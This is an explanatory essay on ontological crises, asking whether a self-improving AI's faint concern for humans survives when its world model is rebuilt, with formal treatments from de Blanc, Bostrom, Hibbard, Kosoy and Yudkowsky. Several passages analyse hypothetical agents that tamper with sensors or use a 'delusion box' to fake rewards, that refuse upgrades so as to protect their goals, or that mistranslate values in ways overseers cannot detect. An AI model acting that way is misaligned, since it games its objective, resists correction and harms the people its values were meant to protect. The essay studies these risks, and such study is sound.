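# Would a self-improving AI's weak concern for humans survive changes in its world model?

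## What happens to an agent's values when its picture of the world changes?

In decision theory and AI research, an *agent* is any person or machine that acts to reach a goal. To choose between actions, it has to predict the results of each using a *world model*, an internal picture of what exists and how things behave. Its *ontology* is the set of objects, states and properties it uses to express that picture. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares, whose turn it is, and little else. A weather model's ontology contains the pressure, humidity and wind speed at each point on a grid.

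To decide what to do, an agent needs a way to rank the outcomes it predicts. This is usually formalized as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent wants many things only as a means to something else, and the things it wants for their own sake are its *terminal values*. If it has several, each has a *weight* in the utility function, which determines how much of one the agent will give up to get more of another.

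A utility function takes descriptions of outcomes as its input, and those descriptions come from the agent's ontology. This dependence can be ignored as long as the ontology doesn't change.

### The warm region

The standard example, from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Say the region is a room and the temperature is 20 °C. In classical physics, the room consists of atoms with positions and velocities, and the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms. The programmers can therefore write the goal as a function that picks out the atoms inside the room from a list, averages their kinetic energy, converts the average into degrees, and returns 1 if the result is close to 20 and 0 otherwise.

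Suppose the agent learns that somebody has left a window open. It now expects slow atoms to come in, so it turns up the heater. Its utility function works as before because the new information is still about atoms. Most learning likewise changes the agent's expectations without disrupting its utility function.

Experiments then convince the agent that the world is quantum mechanical, and it replaces its world model with one whose basic items are quantum states, mathematical objects that encode the probabilities of measurement results. Atoms are not basic in this model, and as de Blanc points out, it may not refer to them at all. The first step of the utility function requires a list of atoms. Without one, the function returns no number, whereas it would still return one for a cold room. A spreadsheet formula fails in much the same way when the column it refers to is deleted. In symbols, the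 utility function *U* assigned numbers to the states of an old ontology, *O*₀. The agent's best predictions are now states of another ontology, *O*₁, and nobody has defined *U* for those states.

An agent undergoes an *ontological shift* when it replaces the concepts in its world model, and not only the beliefs it expresses with them. De Blanc calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. Until the agent has settled how to evaluate the new states, it cannot plan towards its goal, because it has no way to rank plans. For very small models, he proposed computing a map from the new states back to the old ones.

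People go through ontological shifts too. Well into the nineteenth century, many physicists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. When they abandoned that theory, people still wanted warm houses and kept lighting fires. People handle such shifts without a written procedure, and de Blanc suggested finding out how, since an agent meant to serve human values might need to do the same.

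An agent can avoid the crisis altogether if its goal is defined over its own inputs. Whatever turns out to be true about atoms, the thermometer still sends a number down the wire, and the agent could want that number to be 20. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works along these lines by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. The builders want a warm room, for which the reading is only a proxy, and an agent that wants the reading can get it by tampering with the thermometer. The agent is protected from the crisis only because it no longer has a value about the room. A concern for humans, as opposed to some signal that usually accompanies them, is a value about the world outside the agent, so it is exposed to ontological shifts in the same way as the goal of a warm room.

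### New physics and better shorthand

An ontological shift can come from discovering new physics or from finding a more efficient way to represent familiar things. New physics is the more vivid example, but the second source is probably more important.

An ordinary room holds something like 10²⁷ molecules of air, so no practical agent would track it atom by atom. A heating system would use a much coarser model, with items such as "radiator", "window" and "air temperature near the door", and would add finer detail only when a task called for it. Suppose it then finds that a few dozen learned numbers, each summarising a pattern of airflow through the whole building, predict the fuel bill and the tenants' complaints better and with less computation. Its model may then no longer contain "the temperature of this room" as a separate item, even though the system has discovered nothing new about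 nature. The agent might still be able to calculate the temperature from the new numbers, or the new model might have discarded the detail needed to do so.

An AI that rebuilds its own understanding would probably change how it encodes the world many times before it overturned any physical theory. The foundations of physics rarely change, and changing them takes experiments. Quantum mechanics, for example, has stood for about a century. Finding a better encoding takes only more learning, and the agent always has a reason to look for one, because predictions that need less computing power leave more for everything else.

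It is hard to think of a discovery about quantum fields that would much change what counts as a person. A better way of predicting people might matter more, and it is among the first things a capable system would find useful. Such a model might use units smaller than a person, such as separate processes in a brain, or larger ones, such as crowds and markets. How often a better model discards an old concept rather than adding to it is an empirical question. Physicists still use the concept of temperature after the quantum revolution, and an AI might likewise keep the concept of a human.

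### A millionth of an AI's concern

The question concerns an AI that learned from human data and ended up with some concern for humans among its terminal values, but very little, perhaps a millionth or a trillionth of its total concern. A part of a utility function with so small a weight is a *weak term*. The AI then redesigns itself, including its world model.

A weight of a millionth sounds like indifference, and it need not be. Suppose the heating agent mainly wants to calculate digits of pi, and the warm room is its weak term. Let *D* be the number of digits it calculates, as a share of the most it could calculate, and let *H* be 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is not. Then

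*U* = 0.999999 × *D* + 0.000001 × *H*

and heating the room is worth it to the agent so long as this costs less than about a millionth of its digits. For an agent with one computer in a shed, heating is a bad bargain and the room goes cold. An agent that commands all the power humanity now uses, roughly 20 terawatts, would give up as much as 20 megawatts for the sake of *H* (if digits come in proportion to power), which heats a great many rooms. With a weight of a trillionth the same agent would give up only 20 watts, too little for one heater. But a trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly twenty times what humanity uses. Whether a weak term gets anything therefore depends on how rich the agent is and how cheap the thing is that it wants, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very faint kindness could be enough for an AI to spare the people who exist.

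This arithmetic assumes that *H* still tracks the warmth of the room. If *H* tracks something else after the redesign, the agent will make the same small sacrifice for that instead.

The weighted-sum formula is also a simplification. In de Blanc's set-up, a programmer can inspect the ontology and assign utilities to its states by hand, but de Blanc notes that this may not be possible when the agent has learned its ontology from experience. An AI that learns from human data is in that situation. Nobody writes an entry for "human" or assigns it a weight. If the system has any concern for humans, it is stored in the same learned numbers as everything else, and the weighted sum describes how the system would trade one thing against another.

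AI systems do not yet redesign themselves unaided. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of AI, while people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI adds that each generation shapes the next more as AI systems do a greater share of this work.

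### Why protecting a goal is not enough

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a well-known reason to expect that an AI in charge of its own redesign would protect its values. He argues that an agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals (his phrase for terminal values). He calls this *goal-content integrity*. If the heating agent were offered an upgrade that would make it cleverer but indifferent to warmth, it would foresee that its successor would leave the room cold. That outcome is bad by its present standards, so it would decline. The argument doesn't assume an instinct for self-preservation. Bostrom ranks goal-content integrity as in one sense more basic than survival, because software that can copy itself or switch bodies has little reason to care what happens to any particular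 copy, as long as something with its goals carries on.

But the warm region example shows that an agent can keep its goal unchanged and still be left with nothing to pursue. The function that averages the kinetic energy of atoms can stay exactly the same when the agent adopts a new physics, yet be useless there. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent which changes its ontology might also change how it represents its goal, to carry the goal over into the new concepts. He refers the reader to de Blanc for more.

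The agent decided to decline the upgrade by predicting what the world would be like with the successor in charge and scoring that prediction with its present utility function. After an ontological shift, the predictions it trusts describe quantum states, but its utility function is defined over atoms. So the agent can't run this check, which was supposed to protect its goal, until it has decided what the goal means in the new concepts. It could keep the old world model just for scoring, but it would then need a rule for converting quantum states into the old model's atoms, and choosing that rule would also require deciding what the goal means in the new concepts.

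The old goal also doesn't determine which rule is correct. Quantum physics gives the agent at least two ways to interpret "temperature": as average kinetic energy, or as the quantity that determines which way heat flows when two bodies touch. In classical physics the two always give the same answer, so both fit the old goal in every situation the programmers had in mind, and they never had a reason to choose. In quantum physics the two can differ. The conduction electrons in a copper pipe at room temperature have an average kinetic energy that a classical gas would reach only at about 30,000 degrees. An agent that settled on average kinetic energy, and counted the electrons, would conclude that the pipe was far too hot and start cooling it, even though the tenants were comfortable. An agent determined to protect its goal would want the right interpretation, but that determination wouldn't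 help it find out which one is right.

Replacing "temperature" with "humans" and giving that term a weight of a millionth or a trillionth raises three questions. Does the agent keep the term at all? Bostrom allows that an agent may discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. A weak term whose object is no longer in the world model looks like a candidate. If the agent does keep the term, does it now refer to living people or to something else that fits the old concept equally well? And how carefully will the agent decide this, when the term accounts for so little of what it wants?

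## How can a value be translated from an old world model to a new one?

De Blanc proposed computing the rule for converting new states into old ones from the two world models alone, without anyone explaining what the old concepts meant. His method only suits tiny models, so each step can be checked by hand.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ has a column for every current state that lists the probability of each next state. An output matrix *A* has a column for every state that lists the probability of each reading. The actions and readings belong to the agent's body, so de Blanc keeps them the same in both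 models, but the states and their number may differ.

The translation map, φ, runs from the new ontology *O*₁ to the old one *O*₀, because the agent has to look up the old counterpart of each new state it predicts. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The new utility function is *U*∘φ ("apply φ, then *U*"), and the utility of a new state *s* is an average over the old states *o*:

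*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*)

If a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 1, and a 0.3 probability of corresponding to one worth 0, it gets a utility of 0.7.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic (the same structure under different names), φ should match their states one to one. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a matching. The near case matters because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. He concedes that exact isomorphism sounds irrelevant, since an agent gains nothing by switching to an identical model.

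To measure "nearly", he adds a map in the other direction. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse, and he tests how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the approximation *q* equals the true distribution *p* and grows as *q* gives low probability to things that *p* expects. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

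Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The first sum is large if the old model, used through the translation, mispredicts how actions change the new states. The next term is large if a new state and its old counterparts would produce different sensor readings. The remaining terms measure the same two mismatches with the models swapped.

The utility function does not appear in this expression, because De Blanc fits φ only to predictions. An agent would therefore get the same map whatever its utility function, and the map would translate a term with a weight of one millionth the same way as every other term.

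### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns the corridor is five squares long.

De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, stop one square short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. The goal square in the old corridor was both the last square and the fourth from the left, but those are different squares in the new corridor. Similarly, descriptions of "temperature" that fit a single quantity in classical physics fit different quantities in quantum physics.

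His program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that lower the total. Different starts led to different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ, to which the last row adds the resulting utilities:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
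| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares of the new five-square corridor match the ends of the old four-square one, and the squares next to them match too. The middle square has no counterpart, so it is matched about equally to the two old inner squares. The sensors help to determine this matching, because in both models only the last square gives the reading "right end". The agent then walks to the right end, as it should.

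The translation fits poorly at the middle square. An agent that steps right from there is certain to arrive in new square 4, but the translated old model gives that only a 36% chance, and gives about a 50% chance of arriving at the right end. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That holds for the ends, but the middle square translates back to itself with a probability of only 0.28. The corridor goal avoids this problem because it concerns an end. If the agent had wanted to reach old square 2, its new utility would be 1 in new square 2 and 0.503 in the middle, so it would value being in the middle about half as much as reaching the goal.

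De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is intractable for large ones. A world model made of just 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and φ has a column for each state. He also leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

### A good map can give a bad value

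Perhaps the agent doesn't need to compute φ, because evidence strong enough to make it change its ontology will usually suggest how the new concepts relate to the old. Special relativity limited velocities to *c* and also gave a rule for combining them. Under this rule, *u* and *v* add up to (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), which is almost exactly *u* + *v* at everyday speeds, so nobody had to search for a resemblance between the old theory and the new one. Similarly, an AI that replaces one learned encoding with another could run both on the same data and record which states occur together. Translation would then take much less computation than de Blanc's search, at least for situations the AI has already encountered.

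The more serious difficulty is that *U*∘φ can be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. Suppose the agent believes that it lives on a line with ten positions, 0 to 9, and it wants to be as far along as possible, so *U*(*x*) = *x*. It then discovers that each position contains ten finer ones, numbered 0 to 99 across the whole line. The obvious φ divides by ten and drops the remainder. Every position from 90 to 99 now scores 9, so an agent that reaches 90 has no reason to go on to 99. De Blanc's φ is stochastic, and blending neighbouring positions can smooth out such steps. But it blends positions where doing so improves the predictions, and those may not be the positions where the agent's goal requires smoothing.

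One repair is to look for a new utility function whose average over each group of ten equals the old value. The straight line *x*/10 − 0.45 meets this condition, but so do the staircase and infinitely many stranger functions. Choosing among them requires a preference about how to extend preferences, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions, and the old utility function doesn't contain one.

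If an AI's concern for humans used a concept that only distinguished living people from dead ones, and its new model distinguishes a thousand conditions a living person can be in, the staircase translation gives all thousand the same score. The AI could then keep everyone barely alive and rate that outcome as highly as one in which everyone thrives.

Some new states have no counterpart in the old ontology. A dualist who thinks of a person as an indivisible soul steering a body has no state for somebody whose character has changed because part of their brain has died. The probabilities in each column of de Blanc's φ must add up to 1, so φ has to spread that case over the old states and can't mark it as having no counterpart. The old ontology can also separate states that the new one merges. A dualist distinguishes moving a person by teleporter from destroying them and building a duplicate,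 while a physicist may have one description for both. φ can then only average the dualist's values for the two, even if those values are very different.

Such mistranslations could be hard to notice from outside. Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, reproduces AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking of the possible outcomes by danger. He rates the danger as low if the utility function is scrambled so that the agent can't affect what it values. He rates it as greatest if the agent keeps the old utility function with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. The low rating is debatable, because such an agent still has a reason to gather resources in case it finds a way to affect what it values.

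### Two ways to avoid translating

De Blanc objected to goals defined on sensory input because the agent can tamper with the sensor. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out a more formal version of this objection, due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device with which an agent can rewrite its own sensor readings. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to such a box existing, let *r* (less than 1) be the average reward it can earn honestly, and let the box give a reward of 1. Seeking out the box is then worth at least *P*, and doing without it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore seek out the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 83% if *r* is 0.8. An agent whose goal was for its cameras to show contented people could use the box to produce those images, whether or not anyone was contented.

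Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the learned world model instead of from the readings. The designers can't know in advance what that model will contain, so they write the goal as specifications for the agent to match against the structures it learns. For a particular person, the specifications might be a name and address, a physical description and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard uses two simple examples to argue that such agents avoid the delusion box, but he doesn't claim a general proof.

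Matching a specification to a new model also requires translation, so the remedy gives up the protection that sensory goals offered. It may still have an advantage over φ, because an agent that keeps the original photographs can return to them after every redesign, whereas one that translates its last translation could accumulate errors. But an AI whose concern for humans emerged from training has no stored specification to return to.

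The other option is to fix the ontology permanently. The agent may use any model to make predictions, but it may assign value only in terms of the concepts it started with. People arguably do something like this. Someone who accepts quantum mechanics still thinks in terms of tables and friends, uses physics for special cases, and never decides which movements of particles count as pain. This works as long as the old concepts still refer to things, though the agent still needs a rule for translating between its predictive model and those concepts.

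A stricter version would make the agent predict in its original concepts as well. Its utility function would then always be defined, but the agent would have to explain quantum experiments in terms of atoms. It would either grow increasingly confused or invent an elaborate story that fits. Pärnpuu reports AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that such an agent might conclude that atoms are real and that somebody is feeding it an illusion of subatomic particles.

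### Easy shifts and hard ones

Pärnpuu's main argument is that ontological shifts pose several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest are shifts to a finer grain where the two levels are connected by a *bridge law*, a law that contains terms from both theories. For example, the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. An agent that knows this law can substitute one side for the other.

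Translation gets harder when many different lower-level states can realise the same higher-level kind. Pain is the standard example in philosophy, since a human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain although their brains differ. Eye colour is a simpler example, because several combinations of genes produce blue eyes. No single bridge law covers such a kind, so the agent has to recognise that a varied and perhaps open-ended collection of states belongs together. More observation can help, since people who burn themselves react in similar ways, but Pärnpuu warns that behaviour is an unreliable guide to mental states.

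Pärnpuu puts *incommensurable* concepts at the top of the scale. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that when one universal theory replaces another, words such as "mass" stay in use but change meaning, and no logical relation links the old concept to the new. If he is right, the agent could not translate the old concept into the new one by deduction or by gathering more data, and would have to understand both theories. Feyerabend may have overstated the gap. The formula for combining velocities does link Newton's physics to Einstein's, and at low speeds the two theories agree on nearly everything anyone could use an object's mass for.

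A second family of shifts changes the context but not the level of detail. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that improves a town's economy by, among other things, driving people to work. It then learns astrophysics and finds that one commuter makes no detectable difference to the universe. The agent should ignore this wider context. But a program that learned to write using only letters and then discovers punctuation should take the wider context into account. As a test, Pärnpuu proposes simulating whether a change of context makes the original goal more or less achievable.

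Pärnpuu classifies "human" under social context, with other concepts whose content depends on how people use them. A medical system could define humans by their DNA, body parts and normal temperature, but this would work only until patients had computer chips in their brains and artificial limbs. The meaning of "person" has changed even without new technology, since slave-owning societies denied the status to slaves. An agent can learn such concepts from people's speech and behaviour. But it would also learn that people care less about innocent civilians in wartime, and a very powerful agent that did the same could do far more harm than people do.

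That classification seems only partly right for an AI that rebuilds its world model. If its concern was for human bodies, a finer grain is not a great obstacle, because a model of molecules can still locate eight billion bodies. If its concern was for minds, and the new model describes processes in brains, the AI faces the problem of many realisations, which Pärnpuu illustrates with pain. If its concern was for whoever people call human, the main difficulty is social context. Pärnpuu does acknowledge that most real cases mix several types.

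### Later formal work

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), the most developed successor to de Blanc's method, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel consider giving an agent a permanent ontology for its values and requiring every physical theory to come with a map into it. They reject this because the map becomes part of the theory, and an agent that favours simple theories can then be misled by contrived ones. Once a theory has a short way to refer to paperclips, it takes few extra words to add that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red, and the agent would have to take this absurd physics seriously.

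Kosoy and Appel instead define value over computations. A physical theory can describe the world in any terms, and the agent asks which programs the universe is running according to that theory and what those programs output. They extract the answer with a construction they call the *bridge transform*. For example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. If the physical world would look the same either way, nothing in it depends on the output, so the agent has no reason to think that the universe runs the program. If the world would look completely different, the universe must be running it. In between, the probability that the universe is not running it is at most the overlap between what the theory predicts for an output of 0 and what it predicts for an output of 1.

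Their worked example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. An agent that wants gliders looks for places where the universe computes a stretch of Life history, on any hardware, so its utility function stays defined when its model of physics changes. But somebody still has to restate the value in terms of computations. That is natural for gliders, but doing it for humans assumes that the computation is what matters about them, so any machine running that computation would satisfy the value.

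The mathematics also places an odd restriction on the agent's values. The agent can never count running more computations as making things worse, so no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. Kosoy and Appel point out that humans seem to have preferences that break this rule. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

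*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against an assumption behind the whole problem, that a rational agent's preferences are a function over complete physical configurations of the universe. On its alternative view, the agent assigns expected values directly to events such as "the room is warm", without deriving them from such a function. To be consistent, the value of an event must be the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could come about. The agent therefore still has events to value when its theory of physics changes. But it has to spread the old value over newly distinguished possibilities, and the averaging condition again allows the staircase as well as the straight line.

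*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) borrows from linguistics and logic a distinction between the form of a goal representation and its meaning. This describes the warm-region agent well, since the agent's formula survives but loses its meaning. However, the paper offers the distinction as an aid to analysis, not as a method of translation.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to an answer, though they study translation between a person and an AI, not between one agent's old and new world models. They assume that a person values a course of events as a weighted sum of features, and that an AI may describe the same events with different features. They show that if each of the person's features can be written as a weighted sum of the AI's, in a way that fits what the person believes on seeing the AI's behaviour, then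 the AI's features can express any values the person might hold over their own features. They describe their proposal for finding such features in large AI models as preliminary.

The same idea suggests a test for a change in an agent's own world model, such as the heating system's move from room temperature to a few dozen airflow numbers. If some weighted sum of those numbers gives the temperature, the agent can keep its old goal by substituting that sum for the temperature. If no function of the numbers, linear or otherwise, gives the temperature, no choice of φ can recover the old goal.

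## Will the agent keep a value whose object has disappeared from its world model?

An agent that can't find its old goal in its new world model may keep pursuing that goal in worlds it considers very unlikely, or it may pursue its other goals as if it had never had this one. What it does depends on what its utility function returns for the worlds it now believes in.

### A diamond maker with the wrong physics

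Diamond is a convenient test case because it seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers around 1900, who know about atoms but not nuclei, build an agent with unlimited computing power and give it the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The agent can consider every possible universe of classical atoms, but no other kind. In its models, an atom is a basic item with a type number, and carbon is type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

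Our universe isn't on the agent's list, because real carbon atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that "carbon" had always meant nuclei with six protons, and would keep wanting diamonds. This is *rebinding*, attaching an old value to whatever its object turns out to consist of. The agent has no procedure for rebinding and can't even consider the theory that calls for it. Any agent that must predict in its original concepts has to explain the quantum experiments in those terms. The simplest explanation this one can find is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where it believes the computer stands. It is hard to predict what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds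 here for their own sake.

Adding quantum universes to the list would not help if the utility function stayed the same. Suppose the agent now gives quantum universes a probability *q* of 0.999999999. They contain no basic items of type 6, so the function returns 0 for all of them. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (diamonds expected from *a* if the universe is classical)

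The first part is the same for every action, so it cancels out when the agent compares two actions. This would also be true if the function returned 5 or 1,000 instead of 0. The agent might be able to turn a mountain of coal into diamond, or to spend all its resources on signalling to the operators of the imaginary computer in the hope that they will make one diamond. It would choose the signals if they had any chance of working, because turning the coal into diamond would add no utility. When a utility function is constant across all the likely worlds, only the unlikely ones affect what the agent does.

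A weak term behaves differently because the AI weighs it against other goals. Suppose the AI whose main goal is digits of pi also has a weak term, with a weight of a millionth, that concerns humans conceived as indivisible souls. The AI then becomes convinced that souls don't exist, leaving a probability of one in a billion that they do. The term now affects its choices only through that billionth, so the AI would give up at most 10⁻¹⁵ of its digits for the sake of souls. That share is equivalent to a fiftieth of a watt if the AI runs on all the power humanity now uses, or about 380 gigawatts, a fiftieth of humanity's current use, if it runs on the whole output of the Sun.

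The AI might use this power well. A universe with souls could look just like ours, and looking after souls would then mean looking after people. But this protection is weak, because an AI could easily become much more certain that souls don't exist.

### Heat and moving particles

In *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that rebinding should be the default. The article appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment. His main example is about fictional people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely seem happy.

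Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When people picture these particles, they feel no warmth, however fast they imagine them moving. Some despair and conclude that heat is an illusion, that there are only particles without any temperature, and that the nerves in a hand dipped in hot water signal heat that isn't there. Others conclude that heat has turned out to be moving particles, and that the hot water contains as much of it as before.

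Yudkowsky thinks the despair rests on a value judgement that people mistake for a fact. Heat is in fact not one of the basic items of physics. But a person who feels that the world has therefore lost something must also believe that only basic items can be valuable, and no experiment supports that belief. His rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X, though other considerations may change this. For example, people don't feel they have lost a sock when they learn that it is made of threads.

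Yudkowsky deliberately chose an easy example. Anyone can picture fast-moving particles shaking an ice cube apart, and he grants that the gap between mind and brain is wider. *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects more generally that descriptions of such crises usually feature cases where the resolution people would want is fairly obvious. Yudkowsky had already argued that a more complicated link would make the rule feel arbitrary but would not weaken the argument for it.

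Rebinding a value to the nearest available thing can also be a mistake. Suppose people believed in a heat fluid called caloric and decided that caloric made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever in nature most resembles it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky prefers that they return to how they felt about warmth before they adopted the theory, and attach that feeling to moving particles. As a check, they can ask what they would value if they had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told them to be upset about it.

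People can go back in this way because the feeling came before the theory and is still there. An AI whose concern for humans emerged from training may have nothing earlier to go back to. It could keep a copy of its old self to consult, but only if it expected to need one.

### Why consistency does not settle the matter

Yudkowsky then compares three agents. The first is confused. It has feelings about warmth and has learned the physics, but it hasn't worked out how they fit together. The second has erased its feelings about warmth completely, as if it had never had them. The third has attached those feelings to particle motion, and feels about it the way people feel about warmth.

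A wish for consistency gives the confused agent a reason to change, but it doesn't determine which of the other two it should become. The agent that erased warmth doesn't value it and doesn't want to, while the agent that rebound warmth values it and, by Bostrom's argument about protecting goals, would resist losing that value. Neither has an internal conflict to resolve, and neither can persuade the other. The agent without the value would have no more reason to accept that heat is precious than a person would to accept that paperclips are.

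So Yudkowsky appeals to intuition. He says that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere doesn't seem especially sensible to somebody who hasn't yet adopted explicit principles. He admits that he can't offer a firmer foundation, because the confused agent hasn't chosen its foundations yet.

This appeal may have little force for an AI with a weak concern for humans, because it relies on human intuitions that the AI may not share. Also, an AI that drops its human term, *H*, keeps the term for its digits of pi, *D*, so its utility function does not become zero everywhere. The prospect of an empty utility function should trouble it only if its reason for dropping *H* also applies to *D*.

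A person who wrongly gives up a value can also recover more easily than an AI that edits itself. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own code. Someone half persuaded that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings, and may come to value it again. A self-editing AI could delete the value, along with any motive to restore it.

### Do real values survive every shift?

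A more optimistic view is that ontological shifts never destroy real values. On this view, when a shift seems to destroy one, the agent really valued something that still exists, or something that merely accompanied the missing object, or it was following a rule of thumb that served its other values. For example, somebody who disapproves of betting might study probability and decide that every action under uncertainty is a bet, including a trip to buy groceries. The disapproval now applies equally to everything, so it can't guide any choice. But this person presumably disliked the reckless staking of money, and they can go on disliking that. Similarly, people who came to believe that humans are collections of atoms, not immortal souls, revised their idea of what a human is and kept caring about humans.

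Religious belief is a harder case for the optimist because many believers hold that other things are good because God exists and wills them. If they stop believing in God, they also lose the standard by which they judged everything else. A child whose mother had no time to bake the promised cake is disappointed, but his values haven't changed, and he can bake one himself. Yudkowsky would have the former believer go back to the moral feelings that preceded the doctrine, as with caloric, but that works only for someone who had such feelings.

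If a robot that values only conscious experience learned that its universe contains none and never could, it would have nothing to rebind that value to. The optimist can accept this and say that the robot's values are intact and its universe is worthless by their standard. But the value would then score every possible outcome the same, so the robot would act as if the value had been deleted. People who depended on that value for their safety would be no better off. Some optimists go further and suggest defining a value as whatever survives such shifts. That makes it true by definition that values survive, but it leaves open whether an AI's concern for humans was ever a value in this sense.

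History supports the optimists less than it might seem to. Few of the medieval Europeans who thought of people as souls were argued out of it. They died, and later generations grew up using the same word for a different concept. Concern for people lasted through these changes, but mostly not because individuals transferred it from the old concept to the new one.

Individuals who lose their faith are better evidence, since many of them go on loving their families. The *Ontological crisis* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, uses the loss of faith as its clear human example. But the computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that this is a mild crisis at most, because removing gods from a world model that also contains oneself, other people and dumb matter hardly changes it. The severe crisis would be to move human values into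 a model whose basic items are particles, which Dai thinks people have never done. In his view, they keep their everyday concepts and add some rules for when to consult physics. Pain in the everyday model is something like a label attached to a person, so nobody has to work out which particle movements it corresponds to.

If Dai is right, the physicist who still loves her children shows only that a value can last when the old concepts remain alongside the new ones, not that it would last if the new ones replaced them. An AI that added to its model as people do would have a similar advantage, but one that rebuilt its model from scratch would not. Dai doubts that even people can rely forever on keeping their old concepts, since they may one day have many copies of themselves running on unfamiliar hardware, or merge into group minds without clear boundaries.

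Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would want a principled way to move their values to the new model. But evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate them. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. Its utility function then fails as the warm-room agent's did, and the robot crashes. He suggests that people who confront their own crisis directly may not be able to do much better.

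### Dropping values one at a time

Two days later, in *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), Dai described a less obvious way to lose a value. Nihilism here is the view that nothing matters. A *selective* nihilist discards one value for reasons that apply equally to others, but keeps those others without noticing the inconsistency.

Dai's example came from *Timeless Identity*, where Yudkowsky argued from quantum physics that particles have no individual identity that persists over time, so a person can't stay the same person by keeping the same particles. Dai took him to conclude that it is crazy to care about physical continuity, a concern that makes people reluctant to enter a machine that scans and destroys them and builds a duplicate elsewhere. But pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. If absence from fundamental physics were a good enough reason to stop caring about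 continuity, it would also be a good enough reason to stop caring about suffering.

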